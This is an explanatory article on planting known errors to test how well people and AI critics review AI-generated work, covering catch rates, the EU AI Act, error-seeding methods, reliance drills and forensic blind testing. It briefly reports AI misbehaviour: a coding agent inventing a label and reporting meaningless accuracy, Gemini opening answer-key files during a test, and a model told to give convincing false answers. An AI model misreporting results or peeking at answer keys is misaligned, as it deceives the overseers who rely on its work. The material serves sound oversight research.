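# Planting known errors in human review of AI-generated work

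## Why people who check AI-generated work are tested with planted errors

A planted error is a mistake that someone deliberately puts into a piece of work and records, to see whether a reviewer finds it. Organisations that rely on people to check AI output can use planted errors to learn how many mistakes those people catch. Suppose an AI model drafts a one-page brief with figures from three companies' annual filings. Before an analyst checks it, a manager changes one company's revenue from $412 million to $421 million and notes the change in a file the analyst cannot open. If the analyst misses the error, the manager corrects it before anyone uses the brief. After a few dozen such briefs, the manager can roughly estimate what share of wrong figures the analyst catches.

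Without such a test, the manager knows little more than that a check took place. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who get the same brief from the same model. The job takes ninety minutes by hand. One analyst reads the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. A log of completed reviews would hold the same entry for both, and a manager who judged by speed would prefer the second analyst.

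In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief citing decisions that a chatbot had invented. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that courts have since issued a growing number of rulings on fabricated authorities. In one case that went to appeal, neither the filing lawyer nor the trial court had caught the invented cases, and the court's order relied on them. Peer reviewers at leading conferences have also missed fabricated references. These examples show that qualified people miss such errors, but not how often, because they include only errors that someone eventually found. An organisation can't reliably learn the rate by asking its reviewers either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would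 have exposed the fault.

### Why natural errors alone give no catch rate

A natural error is one that an AI system or a person makes unintentionally. For example, in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals to use a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, from a dataset with no record of who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up the missing label from the same variables it then used as predictors, and reported a meaningless accuracy of about 0.90 or more. Eleven of the 20 participants handed in a notebook with this flaw. Ma and colleagues could count these cases because they had seen the agent make the mistake in their pilots and knew what to look for, which nobody does in ordinary work.

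The catch rate is the share of errors of a given kind that reviewers find and report. The errors they find are easy to count, since reviewers leave a trail of corrections, but the total number of errors is hard to know. Lijo's model of checking shows why. In the model, *q* is the probability that an AI draft contains an error, and *s* is the probability that the reviewer finds an error that is there. (The model assumes at most one error that matters per draft.) The reviewer corrects a share *q* × *s* of the drafts and lets a share *q* × (1 − *s*) through with the error still in them. The organisation sees only the product *q* × *s*.

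The number of errors a reviewer corrects doesn't show how many the reviewer missed. If an analyst corrects 4 of 200 AI-written briefs, the AI model may have got only those 4 wrong, or it may have got 40 wrong, in which case 36 wrong briefs went out. Planted errors make it possible to measure a catch rate because the manager knows how many there are. If the manager alters one figure in each of 20 briefs and the analyst reports 13 of them, the catch rate for altered figures is 13/20, or 65 per cent, whatever the model's own error rate. The analyst may not catch the model's own errors at the same rate.

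One could also wait to see which natural errors turn up later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record, for samples of AI-generated research output, whether a person reviewed each item, what defects it had, and whether someone discovered them during review, before production or after. It rates the feasibility of this as low to moderate. Such a record is useful because it contains known failures of review, but it omits errors that nobody ever discovers, and a rise in recorded defects can mean either that the AI system got worse or that people searched harder. Lijo would have an independent auditor re-examine finished work without knowing whether AI was involved. That gives a better estimate of the total number of errors, but it requires a second review by someone who may also miss some.

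### The other basic terms

Of the 200 briefs, the manager altered 20. The other 180 are clean items, meaning items with no planted error. A clean item may still contain natural errors, which are the AI model's own mistakes. Suppose the analyst flags 9 of the 180, and inspection shows that 4 contain natural errors and 5 are sound. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that reviewers wrongly flag, here 5 out of at most 176, or about 3 per cent. The exact rate is unknown because some of the unflagged briefs may also contain errors. A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, because an analyst who flagged every brief would catch every planted error.

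Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error. This month it is at least 24 out of 200, or 12 per cent, but the manager planted most of those errors. Natural prevalence is often far lower. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a finding that AI-written clinical summaries contained hallucinations, statements with no basis in the source, in 1.47 per cent of cases and omissions in 3.45 per cent. A clinician could read dozens of these summaries in a row without seeing a hallucination, even though hallucinations will accumulate in a hospital that produces thousands of summaries.

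Two human tendencies make such errors hard to catch. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. For example, the analyst half-remembers a revenue of $412 million, sees $421 million in a fluent draft, and assumes the draft is right. Vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events, as when the analyst checks the day's first ten briefs line by line but skims the fiftieth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) connects this decrement to how organisations arrange oversight. Oversight that relies on a person to watch a system and step in only on exceptions weakens as that person's vigilance declines, and requiring a person to approve every decision leads to rubber-stamping as the volume grows.

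### Three purposes of planting

People plant errors to measure how well reviewers catch them, to keep reviewers alert, and to build test data for AI critics, which are models that point out possible errors in work. People who report using "seeded errors" do not always say which purpose they had, and what makes a good planted error depends on the purpose.

Planted errors can measure how well people review AI-generated work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models write, defend and test, uses a reviewer's "unaided catch rate on seeded faults, measured periodically" as its indicator of competence. The reliance drill, a proposed workplace exercise in which someone secretly alters AI output, has a similar aim. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) would measure a whole chain of review. At companies that build the most advanced models, AI monitors already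 do most of the checking of AI research work and pass suspicious items to staff. The paper suggests that policymakers look at the share of deliberately seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that both the monitors and the staff miss. This combined miss rate can hide poor human review. If the monitors catch 95 of 100 seeded flaws and the staff catch none of the other five, the combined miss rate is only 5 per cent, even though the staff caught none of the flaws that reached them.

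One reason to plant errors is to keep reviewers alert. Planted errors give them something to find when real errors are rare, and reviewers can be told when they miss one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls known errors planted in an AI agent's output "canaries" and suggests that employers respond to a missed canary with a break, a change of task or retraining. For this purpose, acting on the result the same day matters more than measuring the catch rate precisely.

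Test data for AI critics may involve no human reviewer. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a set of 100 errors, ten in each of ten research papers, drawn from a list of 62 error types. Some errors are deletions. One paper lacks the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main outcome measure, so a critic has to notice that it is missing. The design counts hits and misses but not false alarms. Lijo ran a related experiment on an AI reviewer that checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, against none when it had the true rate. This closely resembles over-trust in a person, but Lijo tested only one model and makes no direct claim about people.

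These purposes conflict. Measurement requires planted errors that resemble natural ones and are rare enough that reviewers work as they normally would. Keeping reviewers alert probably requires more frequent errors and quick feedback, both of which change the behaviour being measured. A fixed set of test errors can be reused on different AI critics, but an analyst who has seen the altered revenue figure once will recognise it the next time.

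Planting known errors and test cases is older than generative AI. In the 1970s, software engineers were already putting known defects into programs to estimate how many unknown ones remained, which is called error seeding. Companies that pay people to label data mix in tasks whose answers they already know. Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags, and employers send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks.

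### The argument that oversight needs testing

The recent interest in planted errors comes from a complaint in several 2026 papers that organisations treat the presence of a human reviewer as a safeguard without finding out whether the review works. *Humanwashing* (2026) names this habit. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "fictional human oversight" to mean an arrangement that looks like human control although the reviewer cannot in practice judge the work independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise or the authority to object. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that a recorded review may then be little evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped anything.

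*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI for cyber investigations and for gathering intelligence from public sources, describes human oversight as the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field. The only directly relevant evidence it found came from ten expert reviewers, who judged adversarial threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones. Ten reviewers are too few to support conclusions about the whole profession.

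An organisation's existing records may not show whether its reviewers are checking the work. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality, and the two should not be confused. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. That follows only if someone has measured the error rate independently and the operator has seen enough items to have met some errors. A reviewer who approves 50 outputs from a system that errs once in 10,000 has given no sign of negligence. A planted error removes the ambiguity for that one item, because approving it unchanged is known to be wrong.

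Kasneci and Kasneci therefore ask for explicit tests of people's ability to review. Their indicators include the "detection rate of seeded review errors", average review time, and how often reviewers override the system or escalate a case. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review can affect future models, because developers often treat user approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour output that is easy to approve, which will make later reviewers' work even harder. This mechanism is plausible rather than documented. Neither paper reports a trial of planted errors on human reviewers; Kasneci and Kasneci call their indicators illustrative. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to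 satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper drawing on policing, argues that meaningful oversight of general-purpose AI demands the time, attention and expertise that the AI was supposed to free up. If that is right, planted errors will expose the shortfall but not fix it, and the organisation will have to give up some of the savings or accept weaker oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a catch rate alone does not show. An analyst who finds every planted error but cannot stop a wrong brief from going out does not prevent the harm it causes.

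### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* (consolidated text, European Commission) requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable those people to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output, and override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

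The organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months.

Neither article requires anyone to plant errors, measure a catch rate or test reviewers in any other way. A regulator might one day ask for evidence behind the word "effectively", but the articles set no threshold and name no method. The duty on automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because a person who knows about the bias can still approve a wrong figure. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, describe how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce and argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of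 the bias.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

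The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. It rewrote the Act's separate duty on AI literacy so that providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. It also allows the Commission to limit certain requirements for AI in products, including those in Article 14, where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements.

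## How planted errors are made

People make planted errors in four main ways. They edit the work by hand, ask an AI model to introduce a mistake, apply a fixed mechanical change to code, or delete something the work needs. To compare the four, suppose an AI model has written this short Python function for a company's billing system:

```python
def late_fee(total, paid, days_late):
    """Return the late fee on an invoice, in dollars."""
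    if days_late <= 30:
        return 0
    fee = (total - paid) * 0.02
    return min(fee, 50)
```

The company's billing policy allows no late fee until an invoice is more than 30 days late. After that, the fee is 2 per cent of the unpaid amount, up to $50. The function's last line applies this limit by returning the smaller of the calculated fee and 50. The function follows the policy, and someone now has to plant an error in it.

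### Editing by hand

An editor who knows the work picks a mistake that people or models have made in it before and introduces it with the smallest possible change. The editor records the old text, the new text and why the new text is wrong. For example, the editor remembers that the company charged a fee of 1.5 per cent until last year, and changes the current rate in the code from `0.02` to `0.015`. A customer who owes $1,000 now pays a fee of $15 instead of $20. The code still runs and looks normal, so a reviewer can find the error only by comparing the rate with the company's policy.

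Planting errors by hand is slow. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early test of AI reviewers for which Liu and Shah made only 13 papers, each with one deliberate error. OpenAI has also paid people to plant errors in code, to train an AI critic. Editors also tend to repeat the same kinds of error. If an editor mostly changes numbers, the test will mostly measure whether reviewers check numbers.

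### Asking a model to introduce the error

A model can produce errors much faster than a person can. The person running the test gives it the work and some rules, and asks for an altered version with an explanation of the mistake. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) did this to create practice bugs for coding agents. They asked a model to rewrite a function with a subtle logical bug, and ruled out syntax errors and changes to the function's inputs. Each request included three suggestions chosen at random from a list, such as reordering a calculation or starting a loop one step late, so that the model did not keep making the same mistake.

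Given the billing function, a model might replace the last two lines with these:

```python
    fee = min(total * 0.02, 50)
    return fee - paid * 0.02
```

This version applies the $50 maximum before accounting for what the customer has paid. The fee is still correct on every invoice up to $2,500, so a reviewer who tests one small invoice will find nothing wrong. It is also correct on larger invoices if the customer has paid nothing. On a $4,000 invoice with $1,000 paid, however, the function returns $30 instead of $50.

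Yang and colleagues also got bugs without asking for them. They removed the body of a function and had the model write it again. Of the new versions, 35 per cent broke at least one of the project's automated tests, compared with 56 per cent when they asked for a bug. The unrequested bugs are natural errors that a failed test has located. In a third approach, a model brought back old bugs by undoing programmers' repairs. In a trial on Django, a web framework, this worked for 92 of 100 past repairs.

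### How FLAWS generates and filters its errors

Xi and colleagues used models to plant errors in scientific papers, and put most of their effort into discarding errors. They started with 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. For each paper, a model listed the main claims that evidence could disprove, then altered the text to undermine each claim in turn. The researchers did not give it a fixed list of error types.

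One paper was about reviewers who secretly agree to get assigned to each other's work. In the original, a reviewer's bid for a paper doubled the score used to assign it. The model changed the formula so that a bid added only 0.1. The new formula looks reasonable, but adding so little would rarely change who gets a paper, so the formula no longer supports the claim that the colluders got up to 30 per cent of the papers they wanted.

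A fresh copy of the same model then checked that each change introduced an error and did not announce it. The model also judged whether the error was too easy, meaning that an AI reviewer would find it more than about 20 per cent of the time. Finally, it searched the altered paper itself, knowing that someone had broken a claim, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. They ran the whole process with two models:

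| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removing easy errors | 1,560 | 632 |
| In papers that converted to PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| Kept, one per paper | 448 | 265 |

Five AI models then looked for the 713 remaining errors. Each could return up to ten suspect passages per paper, and an error counted as found if any of them matched it. GPT 5 found 39.1 per cent, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 35.2, Grok 4 23.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.8. When only the top-ranked passage counted, no model found more than 9 per cent.

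These models, all from 2025, missed at least 60 per cent of the errors left after filtering. The filters had already removed most of the errors that a model could find, including 93 per cent of those GPT 5 wrote, so this rate cannot be applied to errors in scientific papers generally. GPT 5 found 44.0 per cent of the errors that Gemini had written and filtered, but only 30.9 per cent of its own. Xi and colleagues could not tell whether GPT 5 writes harder errors or filters more strictly. An organisation that removes easy errors from a test of its staff will also get a lower catch rate, even if the staff are no worse at their jobs.

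### Applying mechanical changes to code

A mutation operator is a fixed rule for changing code, such as "replace a plus sign with a minus sign". Software engineers mostly use these rules to check whether a program's automated tests detect small faults, which they call mutants. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's system, which has five mutation operators. They replace arithmetic signs, replace connectors such as "and", replace comparisons, insert operators such as "not", and remove statements.

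*SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a three-step procedure. A program finds code of the right kind, checks that the rule can apply there, and edits only the characters that need to change. In the billing function, it might change `days_late <= 30` to `days_late < 30`. A customer who owes $1,000 and is exactly 30 days late would then pay a late charge of $20 instead of none.

This method takes almost no effort and records each error's location automatically, but the program changes code without regard to its purpose, and many of the changes don't matter. Google's developers at first judged 85 per cent of mutants unproductive. A typical one changed the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16, which nobody would want a test for. Filters based on developers' feedback later raised the productive share to 89 per cent. Yang and colleagues found large differences between rules. Swapping the two branches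 of a condition broke a test 49 per cent of the time, while shuffling the order of the functions in a class did so less than 2 per cent of the time. These figures don't measure whether mutants resemble the mistakes that people and models really make.

### Deleting something the work needs

To plant an omission, the editor lists what the work must contain, removes one item and smooths over the gap. In the billing function, the editor removes the maximum fee by changing the last line to `return fee`. A customer who owes $10,000 is now charged a fee of $200 instead of $50. Every remaining line is correct, so to catch the error the reviewer has to know that the fee should have a maximum.

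Paul Litvak made the 100 errors for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, all in psychology papers, with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. AI reviewers did so well on the first version of the test that he could not tell which were better. To make the errors harder to find, he began removing text as well as altering it. For example, he cut a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier results) required.

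On the harder version, the best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial tools brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration, the practice of publishing a research plan in advance, along with its assurance that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without that assurance, readers cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that gave the results they wanted.

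Seven cases is a small sample, and it is harder to establish that an omission is an error. Many sound papers lack such an assurance, so a reviewer who doesn't flag its absence hasn't clearly made a mistake. Litvak spot-checked the errors but did not verify all 100 by hand, and he used a model to decide which comments matched them. GPT-5.5's best run produced 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each paper. Without a count of false alarms, nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. The 71 per cent isn't comparable with the 39.1 per cent in FLAWS, because Xi and colleagues filtered out easy errors more aggressively and allowed only ten passages per paper.

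### Type, severity and difficulty

A catch rate depends heavily on which types of error the test contains. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted four types in papers from eight fields for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. The best system caught 71.6 per cent of the errors overall. It caught 85.2 per cent of flaws in experiments, 83.3 per cent of false claims, 70.0 per cent of reasoning errors, and only 47.3 per cent of small changes to formulas and numbers. Its catch rate would have been nearly twice as high on a test made up of experimental flaws as on one made up of small changes.

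Planting equal numbers of each error type makes the types easy to compare, but natural errors aren't evenly distributed. Litvak spread his errors evenly across types and concedes that the types AI reviewers miss may be the most common in real papers. *BugPilot* (2025) compares the mix of bug types in several collections. Bugs that arose while an AI agent was adding a feature were spread more evenly across types than bugs from SWE-smith, and their mix was closer to that of human-written bugs.

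Severity is the harm an error would do if reviewers missed it. The outdated rate in the billing function costs the company $5 on a $1,000 debt, while the missing maximum overcharges a customer with a $10,000 debt by $150. It's best to grade severity before the review, because people may be tempted to call an error minor once someone has missed it. Xi and colleagues used only errors that would undermine a main claim, and left out lesser weaknesses such as an irrelevant citation.

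Difficulty is how hard an error is to find, which need not match its severity. A misspelt company name may be hard to notice and do little harm. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 1,699 human ratings to grade tasks as easy (1), medium (5) or hard (9). It matched the human rating 75.3 per cent of the time. *BugPilot* measures difficulty by giving a strong coding agent four attempts at each bug. Both methods grade how hard a bug is to fix, which may differ from how hard it is for a person to notice. For human review, a small trial with people who won't take the real test would be a better guide.

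### Errors that break a rule outside the code

Difficulty also depends on what the reviewer knows. Zietsman (2026) tested this in three small experiments, each using five functions with one bug apiece. AI models reviewed each function five times without a description of what it was supposed to do.

The first five bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year calculation that ignored the special rule for century years. Claude found all of them every time. The next five broke professional conventions in fields such as insurance and tax. Claude found three of these every time, a fourth in four of five runs, and the fifth never. The fifth was in a function that estimated an interest rate between two known points by drawing a straight line between them, whereas the bond market's convention is to interpolate on a logarithmic scale. The code was sound by ordinary programming standards, and Claude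 approved it after raising an unrelated concern about sorting.

In the third experiment, Zietsman used four AI reviewers and five more conventions. One function accepted the external cause of an injury as a patient's principal diagnosis, which medical coding rules forbid. None of the reviewers caught the error in 20 runs. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini caught this error, and it did so every time. Claude defended the swapped figures as the official rule.

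A bug could break a convention and still be easy to find. All four reviewers caught an error in an electricity bill every time. The hardest bugs were those where the reviewer didn't know the convention and couldn't infer it from the code. The samples are very small, and five runs on one function are little evidence about other functions. Zietsman chose the bugs to test the hypothesis and calls the results directional. No human reviewers took part, and a hospital coder might have spotted the diagnosis error at once.

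The outdated rate in the billing function is this kind of error. A reviewer with the policy open can find it in seconds, but a reviewer without it cannot know that 1.5 per cent is wrong. Whoever plants an error should therefore record which documents the reviewer will have. Otherwise, a reviewer who missed the error because a document was missing may seem careless.

### How many errors to plant in one item

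Litvak planted ten errors in each paper, whereas Xi and colleagues left one. More errors per item give more data for the same amount of reading, but they can interfere with one another. For example, the billing function can't both omit the $50 maximum and apply it too early. A person who finds three mistakes in six lines may also suspect a test and read the rest more carefully than usual. One error is safer for a short item, but a long report can probably hold several if they are far apart.

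### Checking a planted error before use

A planted error must be an actual error. If 3 of 20 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will catch only 17 and score 85 per cent. Yang and colleagues ran each project's automated tests and kept only the changes that made at least one test fail, which left 50,137 of about 100,000 candidates. That rule works for training coding agents but is poor for testing human reviewers, because a company's automated tests would normally stop such a change before anyone reviewed it. A better planted bug passes the existing tests and fails a new one written to expose it.

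A second person needs to check errors planted in prose against the sources. Xi and colleagues had researchers check 58 of their errors, and 57 were valid. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs and found 33 valid, 2 that were not errors and 5 that were ambiguous, even though a model had already screened them.

The people running the test must also agree on where the error is. In the paper about colluding reviewers, the model altered one formula, but the claim undermined by the change appeared in several places. Xi and colleagues recorded all of these passages and counted quoting any of them as a hit. This is generous, because a reviewer can quote the right passage for the wrong reason. Nguyen and colleagues also required the reviewer's explanation to identify the planted error, which is a sensible rule for human reviewers too. When the planted error is a deletion, there is no wrong passage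 to quote, so the record should state what is missing and where it belongs.

Finally, the edit must leave no clues to the error. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to add a comment pointing out the bug unless told not to. Zietsman had to rewrite descriptions that stated the correct convention and, in another function, removed an unused line that hinted at the answer. Without that line, Amazon's coding assistant caught the error in two of five runs instead of all five. The billing function could contain a similar clue. If the editor changed `(total - paid)` to `total`, the function would no longer use `paid`, and a routine code checker might flag it. The reviewer must not have access to the answer key either. In one of Zietsman's runs, Gemini opened the files that described the correct behaviour before it answered, and Zietsman had to repeat the test with those files made inaccessible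 to the model.

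## How a planted error is run in live work and withdrawn

A planted error has to reach a reviewer who takes the work containing it for ordinary work, and someone has to remove the error before anyone acts on it. For example, the revenue figure in the company brief has been changed from $412 million to $421 million. The analyst will check the brief in the morning, and a client expects it at five.

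### From registration to withdrawal

The manager first registers the error. The entry records the details of the change, the analyst's name and the time by which the wrong figure must be withdrawn. At least one other person needs access to the entry, in case the manager is away then.

The entry recording the planted error has to exist before the analyst opens the brief, because the right answer may be hard to establish later. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas that mixes mock cases into its examiners' work, had this problem with bullets. Its staff mark test bullets with ultraviolet ink, which the examiner can't see, to record which gun fired them. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report in *Blind testing in firearms* that some marks were missing or had rubbed off, so they had to exclude 12 of 570 conclusions from their analysis because nobody could tell what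 the right answer was.

The choice of which brief gets the error, and when, should be random. A manager who chooses will tend to pick a simple brief on a quiet day, and the catch rate will then apply only to those conditions. Some items must be excluded, such as a brief that goes to the client minutes after approval, because nobody would have time to withdraw the error. The register should list these exclusions, since the catch rate doesn't cover them.

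The altered brief then has to arrive like every other brief, in the same queue and from the same account. If the version history shows an edit by the manager at 8.52, the analyst can find the error without opening any filings, so it's safer to alter the draft before it enters the shared system.

The analyst may correct the figure, ask a colleague about it, send the brief back or approve the brief. The manager has to decide beforehand which of these count as a catch. Some cases are borderline. The analyst might write "Is this the right year?" beside the revenue figure, or might cut the whole sentence for length, which keeps the error from reaching the client even though the analyst didn't find it.

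When the analyst approves the brief, the system puts it in a holding queue instead of sending it. If the wrong figure is still there, it is an escaped plant, and the manager changes it back to $412 million. The manager changes only that figure rather than restoring the original draft, because the analyst may have corrected natural errors elsewhere in the brief. Someone then confirms that $421 million appears nowhere in the version that goes to the client.

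The manager tells the analyst the same day that the error was planted and shows them the altered figure next to the filing. An analyst who caught the error also needs to be told, or they may report it as a mistake by the AI model.

Finally, the manager corrects the record. The review log may show that a brief with a wrong figure was approved, which a later reader could mistake for a real failure, so the manager adds a note that the error was planted and leaves the original entry in place. The manager must also remove the planted error from any count of the AI model's own mistakes and from any store of approved drafts that developers might use for training.

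### The reliance drill

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of this process, the reliance drill, for any workplace that uses AI. In a drill, a user receives AI output that has been secretly altered. The user passes by rejecting it, and if they accept it, the investigator running the drill flags them as potentially over-reliant.

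The word "potentially" matters because of how Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives the more usual definition, which is that people over-rely on AI when they accept incorrect advice. Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. If the analyst, working by hand, would have misread the filing and written $421 million anyway, accepting that figure from the draft is over-reliance under the usual definition but not under theirs.

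The stricter definition isolates the harm that comes from using AI. A drill alone can't establish that harm, because it doesn't show what the user would have done without the AI. Hunter and colleagues concede that drills measure only a small part of over-reliance, namely whether users can identify mistakes in text they believe is AI output.

The procedure has five steps. The investigator decides how to impair the AI, assesses the risk, runs the drill, looks for any harm it caused and corrects the over-reliance it revealed.

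Which error to plant depends on the job. If a person with enough time would make no mistakes and a small error would spoil the result, planting one small error is enough. When speed also matters, a slightly wrong answer may be more useful than an exact one that takes longer, so the investigator must judge how wrong an answer has to be before accepting it counts as a failure. If nobody can set that threshold in advance, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting mistakes of varying severity and seeing which ones users miss.

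The investigator can plant an error by editing the output by hand or by instructing the model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues tried the second method on GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, with an exam question about a patient whose second heart sound was widely split. The model typically gives the right answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers, but when told to give a convincing false answer, it answered that the patient had a narrowed aortic valve. Having the model write the error saves labour, but during live work the error would reach the user unless the system held the draft back until someone had checked and registered it.

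The risk assessment involves a trade-off between safety and realism. A drill that interrupts normal work without warning shows more accurately how people behave, but its errors can do real harm. Running the drill in a separate test environment is safer, though people may behave differently there. According to Hunter and colleagues, the choice depends on how confident the investigator is of stopping the drill before it does serious harm. That confidence should be lower where people work under time pressure, where decisions are open-ended or irreversible, and where there are few other safeguards.

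After the drill, the investigator undoes any harm and debriefs the users. Some may have become anxious or started to reject good AI advice, and others may have switched to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor. A user who fails the drill first gets a warning, then a training course if the failures continue. If many users fail, the organisation may have to redesign the task or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI.

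In the proposal's main example, which is hypothetical, doctors use an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' emails, and can edit each draft or send it as it is. In perhaps one email in a thousand, the assistant adds a small but medically important mistake. The email system blocks sending during the drill, so no patient receives the faulty draft, and the investigator can flag a doctor who tries to send it. In a shorter account of the proposal, Hunter and colleagues suggest that the doctors' managers choose exactly when drills happen, to keep them away from critical work. Doctors could also suspend drills when an email needs an immediate answer.

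At a rate of one planted error per 1,000 drafts, a doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would meet one every 20 working days, or about a dozen a year. That's too few to judge one doctor with much confidence, but 40 doctors would together produce about two results a day. If the system blocks all sending during a drill, doctors will soon learn what a blocked email means. Appearing to send the email but holding it in a queue would hide the drill better.

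Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, where they consider it extremely dangerous for an AI system ever to mislead its user. They also rule them out in military command and control more generally, where operators might use AI to detect hostile activity. Drills for these jobs belong in a dedicated training environment. For the military operators, Hunter and colleagues suggest long sessions that require the same sustained watchfulness as the real work.

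They report no trial of a reliance drill, though they outline one with medical students. No later preprint seems to describe a trial by them or anyone else. Some organisations may be running drills without publishing the results.

### Announced, half-announced and secret schemes

In an announced scheme, reviewers know when an item is a test. The catch rate then shows how well they can do when they try, which helps to establish whether they have the necessary knowledge, but it probably overstates how well they do on an ordinary day. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study in which laboratories received one set of samples declared as tests and another disguised as routine work. False negatives and false positives were both more frequent in the disguised set. The study is nearly fifty years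 old and concerns laboratory analysis, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

In a half-announced scheme, staff know that planted errors occur but not when. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), for example, announced in a press release that analysts in five sections did not know whether they were doing real casework or taking a test. Because any item might be a test, staff may check everything more carefully than they otherwise would, so the catch rate may not hold after the scheme ends. They may also start looking for signs of a test instead of errors.

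Staff should behave most naturally if they don't know that planted errors exist at all, but the secret won't last. The first analyst who learns that someone planted the $421 million will probably tell the others. An employer could keep the secret by never telling anyone about a missed error, but then staff would learn nothing from a test they had never agreed to. Hunter and colleagues want a debriefing after every drill, so at most the first drill could be secret.

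### Mock cases at the Houston Forensic Science Center

The Houston centre, which tests evidence mainly for the city's police, has put mock cases into live work since September 2015. It has had to work out how to get false material into a real workflow and keep it from doing damage, which makes the programme a useful precedent even though it doesn't test how people review AI output.

For a mock drink-driving case, the centre's Quality Division, which is separate from the sections it tests, buys blood with a known alcohol concentration and removes the vendor's label. It puts the tubes into the kit that police officers normally use and invents a driver with a licence number and an address. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, an article in the Houston Law Review, describes the next steps. The police let the division reserve a genuine case number, which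 has to fit the sequence of recent cases, and some officers agree to be named as the people who requested the test. The kit goes to the police property room and gets a barcode like any other evidence. Case managers then collect it and pass it to the laboratory.

The case managers also handle most communication between police and analysts, so an analyst is unlikely to call the officer about the arrest. Hundl and colleagues explain that the division tells the officer about the mock case anyway, in case an analyst does get in touch. When the analyst reports a result, the division compares it with the known concentration, allowing for measurement uncertainty.

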